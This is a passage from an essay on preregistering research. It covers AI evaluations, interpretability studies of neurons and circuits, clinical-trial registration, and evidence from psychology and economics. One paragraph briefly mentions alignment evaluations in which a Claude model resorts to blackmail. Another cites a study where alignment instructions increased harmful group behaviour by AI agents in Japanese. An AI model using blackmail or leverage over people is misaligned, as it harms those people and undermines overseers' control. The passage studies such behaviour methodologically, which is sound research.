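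The template deals with existing data mainly through the pilot history. If a team tested 15 wordings of a prompt, readers should know, because the team may have chosen the final wording for the result it gave. Vaccaro does not treat the testing itself as misconduct, since researchers often need to develop a prompt. Researchers can also register rules for adjusting the experiment. For example, they can commit to giving the model 500 more tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and to switching to harder questions if it is above 90%.

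Researchers also have to declare that they have not started collecting data. Vaccaro acknowledges that they could lie, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. They could also misreport their pilot history, for example by testing 40 wordings and reporting only 15. Because the template cannot prevent either kind of misreporting, it is mainly useful to honest researchers.

### Earlier attempts, and a registered study that failed

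Machine learning researchers have already tried preregistration. Bell and Kampman reported in 2021 that major conferences had held several workshops that accepted only preregistered work. In natural language processing, van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed preregistration in 2021, and Søgaard and colleagues debated it in 2023. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reports that completed preregistered studies are still rare and presents one, which had a negative result.

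Researchers wanted to know whether a language model could judge from part of a worked solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. They first registered tests of whether the model gave consistent readings. It failed these tests in two separate campaigns, so they never got to their original question.

In the first campaign, the team ranked four solutions to each problem by the judge's scores, then repeated the measurement. They required a typical rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but got 0.40. In the second, the judge ranked ten candidates at a time. The team sent the same 100 requests again at least a day later and required 99% of the rankings to match exactly, but only 78% did.

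Without a registered criterion, they could have described the second result as a success, because the judge's top choice stayed the same in 95 of the 100 cases and 98.6% of the pairwise comparisons agreed. They had ruled out changing the measure, so they reported a failure.

However, registering the criteria did not make them sensible. In about 84% of the problems in the first campaign, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank. Zhu and Zhang had also set the thresholds before measuring how much the judge's readings normally varied. They estimate that a pilot using about 2% of the study's calls would have shown that neither threshold was reachable.

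Later tests by the same team also show that naming a judge model does not guarantee consistent judgments. Identical requests produced the same ranking about 80% of the time, whether the team repeated them on the same day or on another day. Four providers had similar problems. Researchers should therefore measure their judge's consistency in a pilot and report the pilot before registering a threshold.

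### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose a way to ensure that the data do not exist when a study is registered. Researchers develop their method on current models, then register it along with rules for which future models are eligible. They run the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released after registration. They cannot have adjusted their prompts to suit that model, because they had no access to it.

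The preregistered rules for selecting models must be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies. They can set a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score or a limit on unusable replies. Without such rules, a team could wait for a model that gave the desired result and find a reason to exclude the earlier ones.

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks in which they knew the right answer. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The team assumed people had written all of them, since the reviews predated public chatbots. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and decided which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change what the diarists ate, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time.

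The team tried 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the randomness settings and whether the model received one item or ten at once. Some prompts were deliberately leading, such as one that presented polished or generic wording as possible evidence of AI writing. The team ran the configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and counted a result as manipulated if it exceeded the truth by at least three percentage points. When a configuration passed that threshold, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released that gave usable replies.

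| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0% written by AI | 50% lower on the second day |
| Threshold for a manipulated result | 3% | 53% |
| Manipulated results | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval | 53.5–87.5% | 58.2–83.7% |
| Share of all usable results above the threshold | 12% (23 of 197) | 24% (44 of 184) |

In the diary task, 27% of the manipulated results carried over to the next model, while 24% of all results passed the threshold. Finding a configuration that worked on one model therefore gave a researcher almost no advantage on the next. In the review task, 26% carried over, while 12% of all results passed, so the search gave some advantage.

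The diary threshold was also easy to pass by chance. A model that answered at random would have about a 31% chance of choosing the second day at least 53 times out of 100. Many of the "manipulated" results may therefore have been chance variation, which would often disappear in a new run even on the same model. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional one-sided test would require 59%. Only two diary results reached that level. On the next model, one fell to 51% and the other to 53%, just enough to count as carrying over. The 72.7% figure is therefore weak evidence about how the protocol would handle a strong manipulation.

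They also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had given manipulated results on GPT 5.4, the model released just before registration, and six of them did not give manipulated results on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for the share that fail to carry over runs from about 49% to 97%, even if the cases are treated as independent. The registration had not listed GPT 5.4 among the pilot models. This omission did not inflate the share, because all five manipulated results from the previous release, GPT 5.3 Chat, would have failed to carry over.

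A researcher might try to get around the protocol by registering the configuration with the most extreme result, or the one that had worked most often. With either strategy, at least 60% of manipulated results still failed to carry over. When each provider was analyzed separately, the figure was at least 50%, though some of these groups were small. A researcher could also register many configurations privately and report only the one that worked. Registries can make this harder by blocking near-duplicates or making every record public after a set period.

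The safeguard also has to let true results through. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create a real difference, the next model detected it again about as often as the original model did. Registering does delay the work, since someone who registered on a random day during the period they studied would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model. Waiting for a new model without registering would protect less, because four of the six models released after the registration still gave a manipulated result with at least one configuration.

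### When a result does not carry over

The protocol suits studies that use a model as a tool, such as for sorting reviews or diaries. If the conclusion depends on which model did the sorting, it is a poor guide to the reviews or diaries themselves. In an alignment evaluation, however, the model is often the subject. A claim that one version of Claude resorts to blackmail in a certain scenario does not depend on whether the next version does, since the developer may have trained the behaviour out of it.

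*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports a result of this kind from four preregistered studies of groups of AI agents. Giving more of the agents alignment instructions reduced harmful group behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese. The English effect appeared in all three model families compared, so it supports a broader claim than the Japanese effect, which was specific to one model. The Japanese finding could still be true of the original model, because the models may differ. New runs on that model would test the finding better than runs on other models.

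A registration should state what a failure would mean. If the claim is that AI agents in general pose a risk, failure on the next model counts against it. If the claim concerns one model, the team should keep that model and change something else, for example by asking another group to write new scenarios after the registration date. The team could not have tuned its method to those scenarios, even with full access to the model.

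### Separating exploration from confirmation in interpretability

Interpretability researchers can use the same approach by looking for an explanation in one place and testing it in another. The "Mary and John" circuit offers a simple case. A team could search for the important heads using some sentence patterns, register the resulting circuit and the performance it expects, and then test it on patterns it had set aside. There are at least three kinds of material to set aside:

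- **New prompts** test whether the explanation holds for other inputs to the same model.
- **Another training seed** means a network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. It tests whether the finding depends on one training run.
- **Another checkpoint** is a copy of the network saved at a different point in training. It is a weaker test than another seed, because the two copies share part of their history.

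Some findings appear across seeds. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites Gurnee and colleagues, who found families of neurons shared by independently trained GPT-2 models. But neuron 50 in one network has no particular connection to neuron 50 in another, so the team must register a rule for matching neurons. Otherwise, it could search the second network for whichever neuron fits best.

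Setting data aside still relies on trust, since a team could look at the confirmation prompts early. With a small network, researchers can instead train the second copy after they register, so nobody can have examined its weights beforehand. Training a second copy is too expensive for the largest models, but many circuit studies use small ones.

### An example: do 90% of neurons have one main job?

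*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenges the common view that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two directions separately as "poles". Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, the essay estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

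According to the essay, the figure depends on how researchers count. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so it seems to have more jobs if researchers include the weak responses. They also have to decide whether related idioms in two languages count as one job or two.

Another choice is whether to look at a neuron's inputs or its outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two functions if researchers group the texts that activate it by subject, but one if they look at the word it promotes. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. That does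 not confirm the 90% estimate, because a neuron can have unrelated functions at different times.

In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used each description to sort 20 new examples into those that activated the neuron and those that did not. A team could preregister this procedure, but a high score on this kind of test would not establish that a neuron responds to only one kind of text. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron with an automated interpretability score of 0.93 that responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The judge must therefore also assess whether the texts that activate a neuron have one thing in common.

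*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which studies single weights instead of neurons, reports how its results vary with the threshold, the judge model and the number of candidates considered. A registration would need to fix the same kinds of choices. A plan for the 90% claim might look like this:

| Choice | Registered plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | More than 85% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job |
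| Sample | 1,000 poles chosen at random from all layers, leaving out any that the essay describes |
| Texts | For each pole, 20 passages chosen at random from the 3% of a named text collection that activates it most strongly |
| One main job | One description of at most 15 words, with no "or", fits at least 18 of the 20 passages |
| Judge | A named model with downloadable weights and fixed instructions, which the team runs itself |
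| Unclear cases | Count as not having one main job |
| Controls | Sets of passages taken from two unrelated neurons, and a copy of Qwen3-32B with random weights |
| Decision | Supported if the 95% interval is entirely above 85%, contradicted if it is entirely below, and otherwise inconclusive |

The 85% boundary is a judgement, because "roughly 90%" does not specify what would count as wrong. The team could choose another figure, but it must do so before seeing the results. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, gives some support for the 3% cutoff. It found that neurons in a related model had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3%.

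The judge will make mistakes, so the team should measure its error rates in a pilot. Let s be the share of true single-job poles that the judge classifies correctly, and f the share of mixed ones that it wrongly accepts. The team could estimate s from poles on which human reviewers agree, and f from the sets that combine two unrelated neurons. It can then correct the result:

corrected share = (observed share − f) / (s − f).

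Suppose s is 95%, f is 5%, and the judge accepts 860 of the 1,000 poles. The corrected share is (0.86 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 90%. If the team treats the error rates as exact, the 95% interval is about 87.6–92.4%, which supports the claim. Without the correction, the interval is about 83.7–88.0%, which is inconclusive. A team that saw the data before deciding whether to make the correction could choose between these two conclusions.

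Running the judge on the team's own computers would stop a provider from changing it during the study but would not make it perfectly consistent. Zhu and Zhang found that software designed to give repeatable answers helped only when the server had little traffic. The team should therefore repeat some judgements under the conditions of the real study and report how often they match.

The random-weight copy is a null model. If it also scored around 90%, the claim about Qwen3-32B would still be true under the registered definition, but it would be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

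The team could register a second test on the first model of similar size whose weights are released for download after the registration date. This would test whether the finding applies beyond Qwen3-32B, but a failure would not refute the claim about that model. Research on a related question gives some reason for caution about generalizing from one model. Tigges and colleagues found that their model could run on its most active 7.8% of neurons in the layers they tested, with only a 2.9% rise in its prediction error. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed was 37.9% in the smallest model and 21.5% in the largest.

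### What about exploratory research?

Many interpretability researchers begin without a hypothesis. They look at what activates a neuron, notice a pattern and follow it. Wang and colleagues could not have registered a prediction about backup heads, which they discovered when an experiment gave an unexpected result. If journals accepted only registered studies, researchers might stop looking for surprises. Bell and Kampman note that even psychologists disagree about whether preregistration suits computational research.

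Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore as much as they like, provided they label the work as exploratory. They need to register only confirmatory claims, which are those they present as having passed a test. Under this rule, Wang and colleagues could report the backup heads as a discovery and then register a prediction about them in another model. Bell and Kampman add that researchers who cannot predict what an open-ended search will find can still register the search method or the range of settings they will try.

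This reply is convincing, but it depends on readers keeping the label in mind. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns readers not to treat the 90% figure as precise, so on those terms it does not need preregistration. Anyone who cites the figure as established fact, or relies on it to decide that a model is safe to release, is treating it as a confirmatory result and should have a registered test to support it first.

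Some safety research also has to start after an incident. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability researchers now put more effort into investigating unwanted behaviour by AI systems. They cannot register a hypothesis about an incident before it happens. But if they conclude that a certain pattern of activations led to the behaviour, they can register that pattern and a threshold for detecting it, then test both on later incidents.

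## Did registering clinical trials reduce unreliable findings?

Most evidence on whether registration works comes from outside AI research, and medicine has the longest record. An entry in a public trial register lists the trial's design, who can take part, and its primary and secondary outcomes.

### How registration became compulsory

In 1997, the US Congress told the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, to create a public register of trials of experimental drugs for serious diseases. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in February 2000. At first it listed mainly NIH-funded trials, according to the register's own account, *History, Policies, and Laws*.

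In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration a condition of publication. Teams that began recruiting from July of that year had to register before enrolling their first patient. In *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) found that teams in their sample had registered only 5 of 162 earlier trials (3%) by about the time the trials began, compared with 69 of 133 later ones (52%). The rule changed what researchers did, although teams still missed the deadline in nearly half of the later trials.

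A 2007 law required teams to register more kinds of trial and to submit summary results for some of them. Teams that broke the law could lose NIH grants and be fined up to $10,000 a day. Detailed regulations took effect only in January 2017, according to the register's *Background* page. Zarin (2016) describes a matching NIH policy that covers every trial the agency funds, including trials the law doesn't cover.

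### Fifty-five heart-disease trials

The most striking evidence for registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). It covers the large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH, funded between 1970 and 2012. Each trial cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. One trial in each period found harm, and the rest found no significant effect.

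All of the later teams, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their trials before publishing the results. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that earlier researchers could measure many things and then present the most successful as the main outcome. Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the later teams had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, as many as 14 of the 25 (56%) could have reported a success, which is almost the same as the earlier rate.

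This shows that the later teams had something to gain by switching primary outcomes, but not that the earlier teams had switched. The earlier teams named a primary outcome in 23 of their 30 papers, but without a register, a reader can't tell when they chose it.

### Could something else explain the fall?

The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few trials. Its 95% interval runs from about 28 to 69 percentage points. Four large research programmes produced ten of the later trials, so the trials were not all independent, but counting each programme once makes little difference to the result.

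The trials also changed in ways that could have made success harder. Many early teams measured indirect outcomes such as blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can improve without preventing heart attacks. Later teams mostly counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths. They also ran more trials of hormone therapy for women after menopause, none of which showed a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin list every trial with its main outcome, so readers can recalculate the rates without these differences.

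| Trials included | Benefit, published before 2000 | Benefit, published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 of 30 (57%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Each research programme counted once | 17 of 30 (57%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Only those whose main outcome was illness or death | 7 of 14 (50%) | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| All except hormone therapy after the menopause | 16 of 29 (55%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

The fall is about as large in every row, so none of these three differences explains it.

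Better standard care is harder to rule out as an explanation for the trend. Patients in a placebo group still receive ordinary treatment, and if that treatment already prevents most heart attacks, a new drug has fewer left to prevent. Kaplan and Irvin point out that later trials did no better against a placebo than against an active treatment. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because both comparison groups had modern care, and Kaplan and Irvin accept that better care could explain the trend.

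They are more confident that the drugs had not become worse, because regulators had already approved all the treatments, although an approved drug can still fail when researchers test it for a new purpose. Deaths offer a partial check, because a team can't easily redefine them. Five of the earlier trials found a significant fall in deaths from all causes, while at most one of the later trials did. This may reflect a real change in the drugs or the patients, but the difference was not statistically significant.

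Other things also changed at about the same time. Journals had begun to adopt the CONSORT reporting guidelines, and the share of papers with a participant flow diagram rose from 17% to 56%. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Registration went from none of the trials to all of them around 2000, so researchers cannot use these data to separate its effect from that of anything else that changed then.

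A further problem is that 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, so their teams could not have used ClinicalTrials.gov when they began. Only one of the 18 showed a benefit. Registering partway through a trial can still prevent a team from switching outcomes if nobody has seen the results, but it cannot have influenced how the team planned the trial. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

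### Registered and unregistered trials from the same years

Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same period reduces the chance that changes in drugs and care over time explain the difference. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,122 randomised trials from all areas of medicine, published in December 2012. The main outcome was positive in 52.1% of registered trials and 60.9% of unregistered ones. After adjustment for size, funding and some design features, registered trials were 0.87 times as likely to be positive (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.98).

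Odutayo and colleagues call this "little evidence of a difference", which is slightly too dismissive, because the interval does not include zero difference. Still, a gap of 9 percentage points is far smaller than the 49 points in the heart-disease trials. Smaller comparisons found even smaller differences. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* reports significant main results in 52.7% of registered acupuncture trials and 55.9% of unregistered ones. Rasmussen, Lee and Bero's *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (2009), as summarised by Dechartres and colleagues, found that registered and unregistered trials of new cancer drugs were equally likely to favour the drug.

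In the 2012 trials, the main outcome was positive in 52.3% of those registered on time and 52.0% of those registered late. This similarity also counts against a simple causal explanation. If registration works by committing researchers to an outcome in advance, registering after the trial has started should have little effect, and registering once the results are known should have none. Teams that register, whether on time or late, may simply be more careful.

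Other evidence supports that interpretation. *Clinical trial registration was associated with lower risk of bias* examined 1,177 trials and found that registered trials had a lower risk of almost every kind of bias it assessed. Dechartres and colleagues compared trials of the same treatment and found that those registered late or not at all tended to report larger benefits. Their odds ratios were about 19% more favourable, but the uncertainty interval ran from 35% more favourable to 2% less favourable. The team had too few trials to separate the effect of registration from those of funding, size and quality.

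A recent review of exercise after knee replacement, *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* (Grønfeldt, Husted and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger gap. The average benefit was 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much patients vary) in trials registered in advance, 0.67 in those registered late and 0.59 in unregistered ones. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one, so the trials registered in advance showed almost no benefit on average.

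The trials registered in advance again differed in other ways. They were about twice as large as the others and typically measured patients after 180 days, when an early benefit could have faded, instead of after 60 or 70. Only 4 of the 13 reported a single main outcome that matched an unaltered entry in the register. It is hard to attribute the whole gap to committing to a main outcome in advance, because most of these teams did not clearly make or keep that commitment.

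Nobody has randomly assigned researchers to register or not, and Wang, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, found that studies of what inflates trial results rarely control fully for other differences between trials. Registration probably reduces false positives somewhat, and the heart-disease trials probably overstate its effect. Those trials also had an involved funder that could hold researchers to their plans. In the 2012 comparison, a registered trial counted as positive if the main outcome in the published paper was significant, even if the team had registered a different outcome.

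### How often researchers switch outcomes

Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from the ones registered. A team might drop the registered main outcome, promote a secondary one in its place, or measure the same thing at a different time. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, looked for outcome switching in every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each trial's paper with a protocol from before the trial began or, if none was public, with the trial's entry in the register.

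The 67 trials had 97 registered or planned primary outcomes, and the papers reported 76% of them correctly. They reported only 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also included 365 new outcomes (an average of 5.4 per trial) without saying that they were new. COMPare followed CONSORT in allowing any disclosed change, but 58 of the 67 papers (87%) still had at least one discrepancy. The team sent the journal a correction letter for each of these papers.

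| Journal | Trials | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. The *BMJ* published the two letters it received only as online comments, but formally corrected one of the papers. CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers, although the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it had never required authors to comply.

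Its editors also said that interested readers could compare the paper with the register themselves, which took COMPare's trained team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* said that errors in a register were more a matter for the people who run it. Both journals cited a lack of space for all the planned outcomes, which is hard to accept because the papers included so many new ones.

Editors at *Annals* argued more persuasively that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". This is a good reason to let researchers change an outcome, but only if they disclose the change. The editors also said they had found nothing in the papers they rechecked that would alter the interpretation of the trials. COMPare had not tried to judge this, and it counted a paper even if only one secondary outcome was missing, so its figure of 87% does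 not mean that 87% of the conclusions were wrong. More seriously, 13 of the 67 papers left out at least one planned primary outcome altogether.

The problem extends well beyond those five journals. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 earlier checks covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimates that 29–37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Results varied so much between checks that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 10% to 68%. Newer checks did not find clearly fewer discrepancies than older ones.

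Researchers rarely disclosed the changes. They mentioned a discrepancy in an estimated 4–19% of the studies that had one. In *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, 23 of 101 trials had switched a primary outcome, and the researchers disclosed none of these switches in their papers.

Not all changes to planned outcomes are p-hacking. Where the reviewers could tell whether a change favoured a significant result, it did in about half to two-thirds of cases. Trials with a discrepancy were no more likely to have significant results than trials without one. Some teams were probably careless, or had good reasons that they did not give. For one trial, COMPare found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registers and a protocol.

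### What a register achieves when researchers depart from it

A register lets other people catch researchers who switch outcomes, although it doesn't stop them from switching. COMPare could check for this because ClinicalTrials.gov keeps old versions of each entry. If a team had edited its outcomes, the checkers could go back to the version from before the trial started.

Someone still has to compare published trials with their registrations, and journals mostly have not done so. The 2023 review mentions a trial in which journals sent peer reviewers information about the registration, but this did not reduce discrepancies. Reminders to reviewers about reporting checklists also achieved little.

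A register also reveals trials that never reach a journal. The heart-disease comparison could not measure this benefit. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers nearly always publish them. For most trials, outsiders need a list of what researchers started before they can count what is missing. *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, from the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, uses the register to identify overdue results and the sponsors responsible for them, among trials that fall under the 2007 law. The institute says it does this because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, does not publicly track compliance.

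The FDA does act in individual cases. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that in October 2026 the agency wrote to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, about missing results. The law requires results to appear in the register, but a journal article can still emphasise a different outcome.

### Which features mattered, and which AI research lacks

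Researchers registered their trials because they were required to. The journal editors' rule had a large effect because most researchers need to publish, and the 2007 law added a duty to report results even if no journal would publish them. Neither stopped outcome switching, since journals seldom checked papers against the register. AI research has no equivalent of either rule. NeurIPS requires authors to submit a checklist with the finished paper, but not to register the study before running it. AI companies can also publish evaluations on their own websites, where journal or conference rules would not apply.

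A registration is easy to check when it names a single main outcome. In the heart-disease trials, having one main outcome made it possible to distinguish the 2 trials that succeeded on it from the 12 that had a positive result on some other outcome. Seven of the 13 knee-replacement trials registered in advance had several primary outcomes in the register, the paper or both, which left their authors room to choose among them.

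AI researchers could register a main outcome without waiting for a new rule, but they have no settled custom of naming one. In the blackmail evaluation, a team could register the share of runs in which the model makes an explicit threat. If its paper then led with the share containing any manipulative language, readers could see that the outcome had changed. For the "Mary and John" circuit, the main outcome could be the gap between the scores for the two names or the percentage of sentences the circuit gets right, and a circuit can do well on one measure but badly on the other.

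AI researchers can already post a dated plan in a public archive, but no common register lists the evaluations people have started. This gap matters more than it would in medicine, where trials also leave records in applications to ethics boards, funders and drug regulators. The 2023 review includes checks of published papers against these applications. A company can test its own model on a thousand prompts without applying to anyone, so if it drops the evaluation, outsiders may never learn that it took place. A voluntary register would not reveal these cases, because the company could leave them out.

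## Did preregistration and registered reports make psychology and economics more reliable?

Psychologists and economists adopted registration later than medical researchers, and mostly by choice. As in medicine, nobody has randomly assigned researchers to register or not, so those who preregister may already be more careful than those who don't.

### Preregistered and unregistered studies in psychology

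*Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, is one of the closest comparisons of preregistered and unregistered studies. It paired each of 193 preregistered studies with an unregistered one from the same year that cited many of the same sources. The preregistered studies had all earned either a badge from a journal or a $1,000 prize from the Center for Open Science for publishing preregistered research.

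If preregistration curbs p-hacking, the preregistered studies should have fewer positive results and smaller effects.

| | Preregistered | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results, average per study | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect (roughly a correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sample size based on a power analysis | 55% | 23% |
| Median number of participants | 216 | 116 |

Preregistered and non-preregistered studies had almost the same share of positive results, and the difference in effect size was not statistically significant. But the preregistered studies had clearly larger samples and more often included a power analysis to work out how many participants were needed.

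These results are weaker evidence against preregistration than they seem, because the team counted different things in the two groups. In the preregistered studies, they counted results that matched a registered hypothesis. In the others, they counted nearly every test in the results section, since it was often hard to tell which hypothesis was the main one. Researchers have the most reason to p-hack their main result, so including minor ones probably lowered the rate of positive results for unregistered studies. Research that counted only the first or main hypothesis in ordinary psychology papers has found positive results 79% to 96% of the time.

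The estimate is also imprecise. Its 99% interval is compatible with preregistration lowering the share of positive results from 68% to about 55%, or raising it to about 79%. Larger samples also detect more true effects, which could hide a fall in false positives. The team still found no difference after adjusting for sample size, but called this a crude test.

Two earlier comparisons did find fewer positive results in preregistered studies. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) reported 64% in preregistered studies and 79% in others, and Toth and colleagues (2021) reported 48% and 66%. But both teams counted registered reports as preregistered studies, so part of the difference may come from journals agreeing to publish negative results.

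### Does an analysis plan matter?

The American Economic Association opened a register for randomised trials in 2013. Teams can choose whether to attach a pre-analysis plan describing how they will analyse the data, and only about half do. Researchers can therefore compare registration with a plan to registration without one.

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from all 314 articles on randomised trials that 15 leading economics journals published from 2018 to 2021. Of these articles, 83 were preregistered, and 44 of those included a pre-analysis plan.

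The team mainly used a caliper test, which compares how many test statistics fall just above and just below 1.96, the threshold for significance at p < 0.05. If nobody favours significant results, the two counts should be about equal. A surplus just above the threshold suggests p-hacking, publication bias or both, but the test can't distinguish between them.

Brodeur and colleagues found that preregistration alone made little difference. Among results near the significance threshold, the share that were significant was about 2 percentage points lower in preregistered trials, which could easily be chance (p = 0.449). Among the preregistered trials, however, the share was about 10 points lower when the team had a pre-analysis plan. They also estimated how much more likely journals were to publish a significant result than a non-significant one.

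| Trials | Relative chance of publication if significant |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| Preregistered | 1.65 |
| Preregistered without a plan | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with a plan | 1.38 |

They conclude that registration makes results more credible only when it includes a plan. The evidence for this is thin. The comparison was exploratory and rests on 44 articles with a plan and 39 without. It found no difference around the weaker 10% significance threshold. More importantly, trials with a plan did not do significantly better in the caliper test than unregistered trials, as they should have if plans restrain p-hacking. Part of the gap therefore comes from registered trials without a plan doing unusually badly, perhaps because of who chose to register that way.

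Many of the registrations could have done little to constrain researchers. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if researchers registered it before it ended, and only 29 trials were registered before they began. About a third of the estimates in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. Some registrations listed an outcome as broad as "health outcomes" rather than one that could be checked, such as "incidence of cardiac arrest".

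Requiring registration did not solve this. The association's journals have required it for submitted field experiments since January 2018, yet only 35% of the test statistics in those journals came from articles that met the team's definition of preregistered. Some of the articles were probably submitted before the rule took effect, but authors could also comply by registering after the trial had ended.

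### Registered reports and riskier hypotheses

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known, with ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Allen and Mehler (2019), cited in O'Mahony's *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (2023), similarly found that 60.5% of the hypotheses in 113 registered reports were not supported.

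The difference is far larger than any found for ordinary preregistration, but researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports. Those who doubt a famous finding have good reason to seek a promise of publication before repeating the experiment, while those confident of a positive result may see no point in waiting for the extra review.

We can estimate how much this could explain by assuming that studies have 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. If 52% of the hypotheses in registered reports are true, then 44% of the results will be positive (0.80 × 0.52 + 0.05 × 0.48). If authors instead chose safer hypotheses, 80% of them true, the positive rate would rise to 65%. Even if every hypothesis were true, the rate would be only 80%.

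The choice of hypotheses could therefore account for a good part of the gap, but it cannot explain how ordinary papers reach 96%. Without p-hacking or publication bias, researchers would have to test almost nothing but true hypotheses, with at least 96% power, to reach that rate. The typical psychology study has far less power than that. P-hacking, publication bias or both must therefore account for much of the 96%, whatever kind of hypothesis researchers save for registered reports.

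Scheel and colleagues drew their ordinary papers at random from those containing a phrase such as "test the hypothesis", without matching them to the registered reports by journal or topic. O'Mahony tried to make the comparison fairer by matching each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, as similar as possible in topic, design and participants. The thesis also covers every hypothesis in a paper instead of only the first. Registered reports still had a lower rate of supported hypotheses.

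Matching by topic does not make the hypotheses equally likely to be true, though. Of two papers on memory in the same journal, one may test a safe prediction and the other a doubtful one. O'Mahony accepts that the study cannot establish cause. In a smaller part of the thesis, O'Mahony looked for HARKing in 12 registered reports and 12 ordinary papers, and found signs of it only in the ordinary papers. We would expect this if the format works, but 24 papers are too few to show how large the difference is.

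None of these studies repeated the experiments. A higher share of negative results suggests that fewer results are going unpublished or being reworked, but it does not directly show that the positive results in registered reports are more often true.

### Do researchers follow their plans?

Ordinary preregistration may have so little visible effect partly because researchers often depart from what they registered. In *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) compared the hypotheses in 459 preregistrations with those in the published articles.

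| Change between preregistration and article | Studies affected |
|---|---|
| Left out a registered hypothesis | 52% |
| Added a hypothesis | 57% |
| Changed the predicted direction | 18% |
| Demoted a main hypothesis to a secondary one | 1% |
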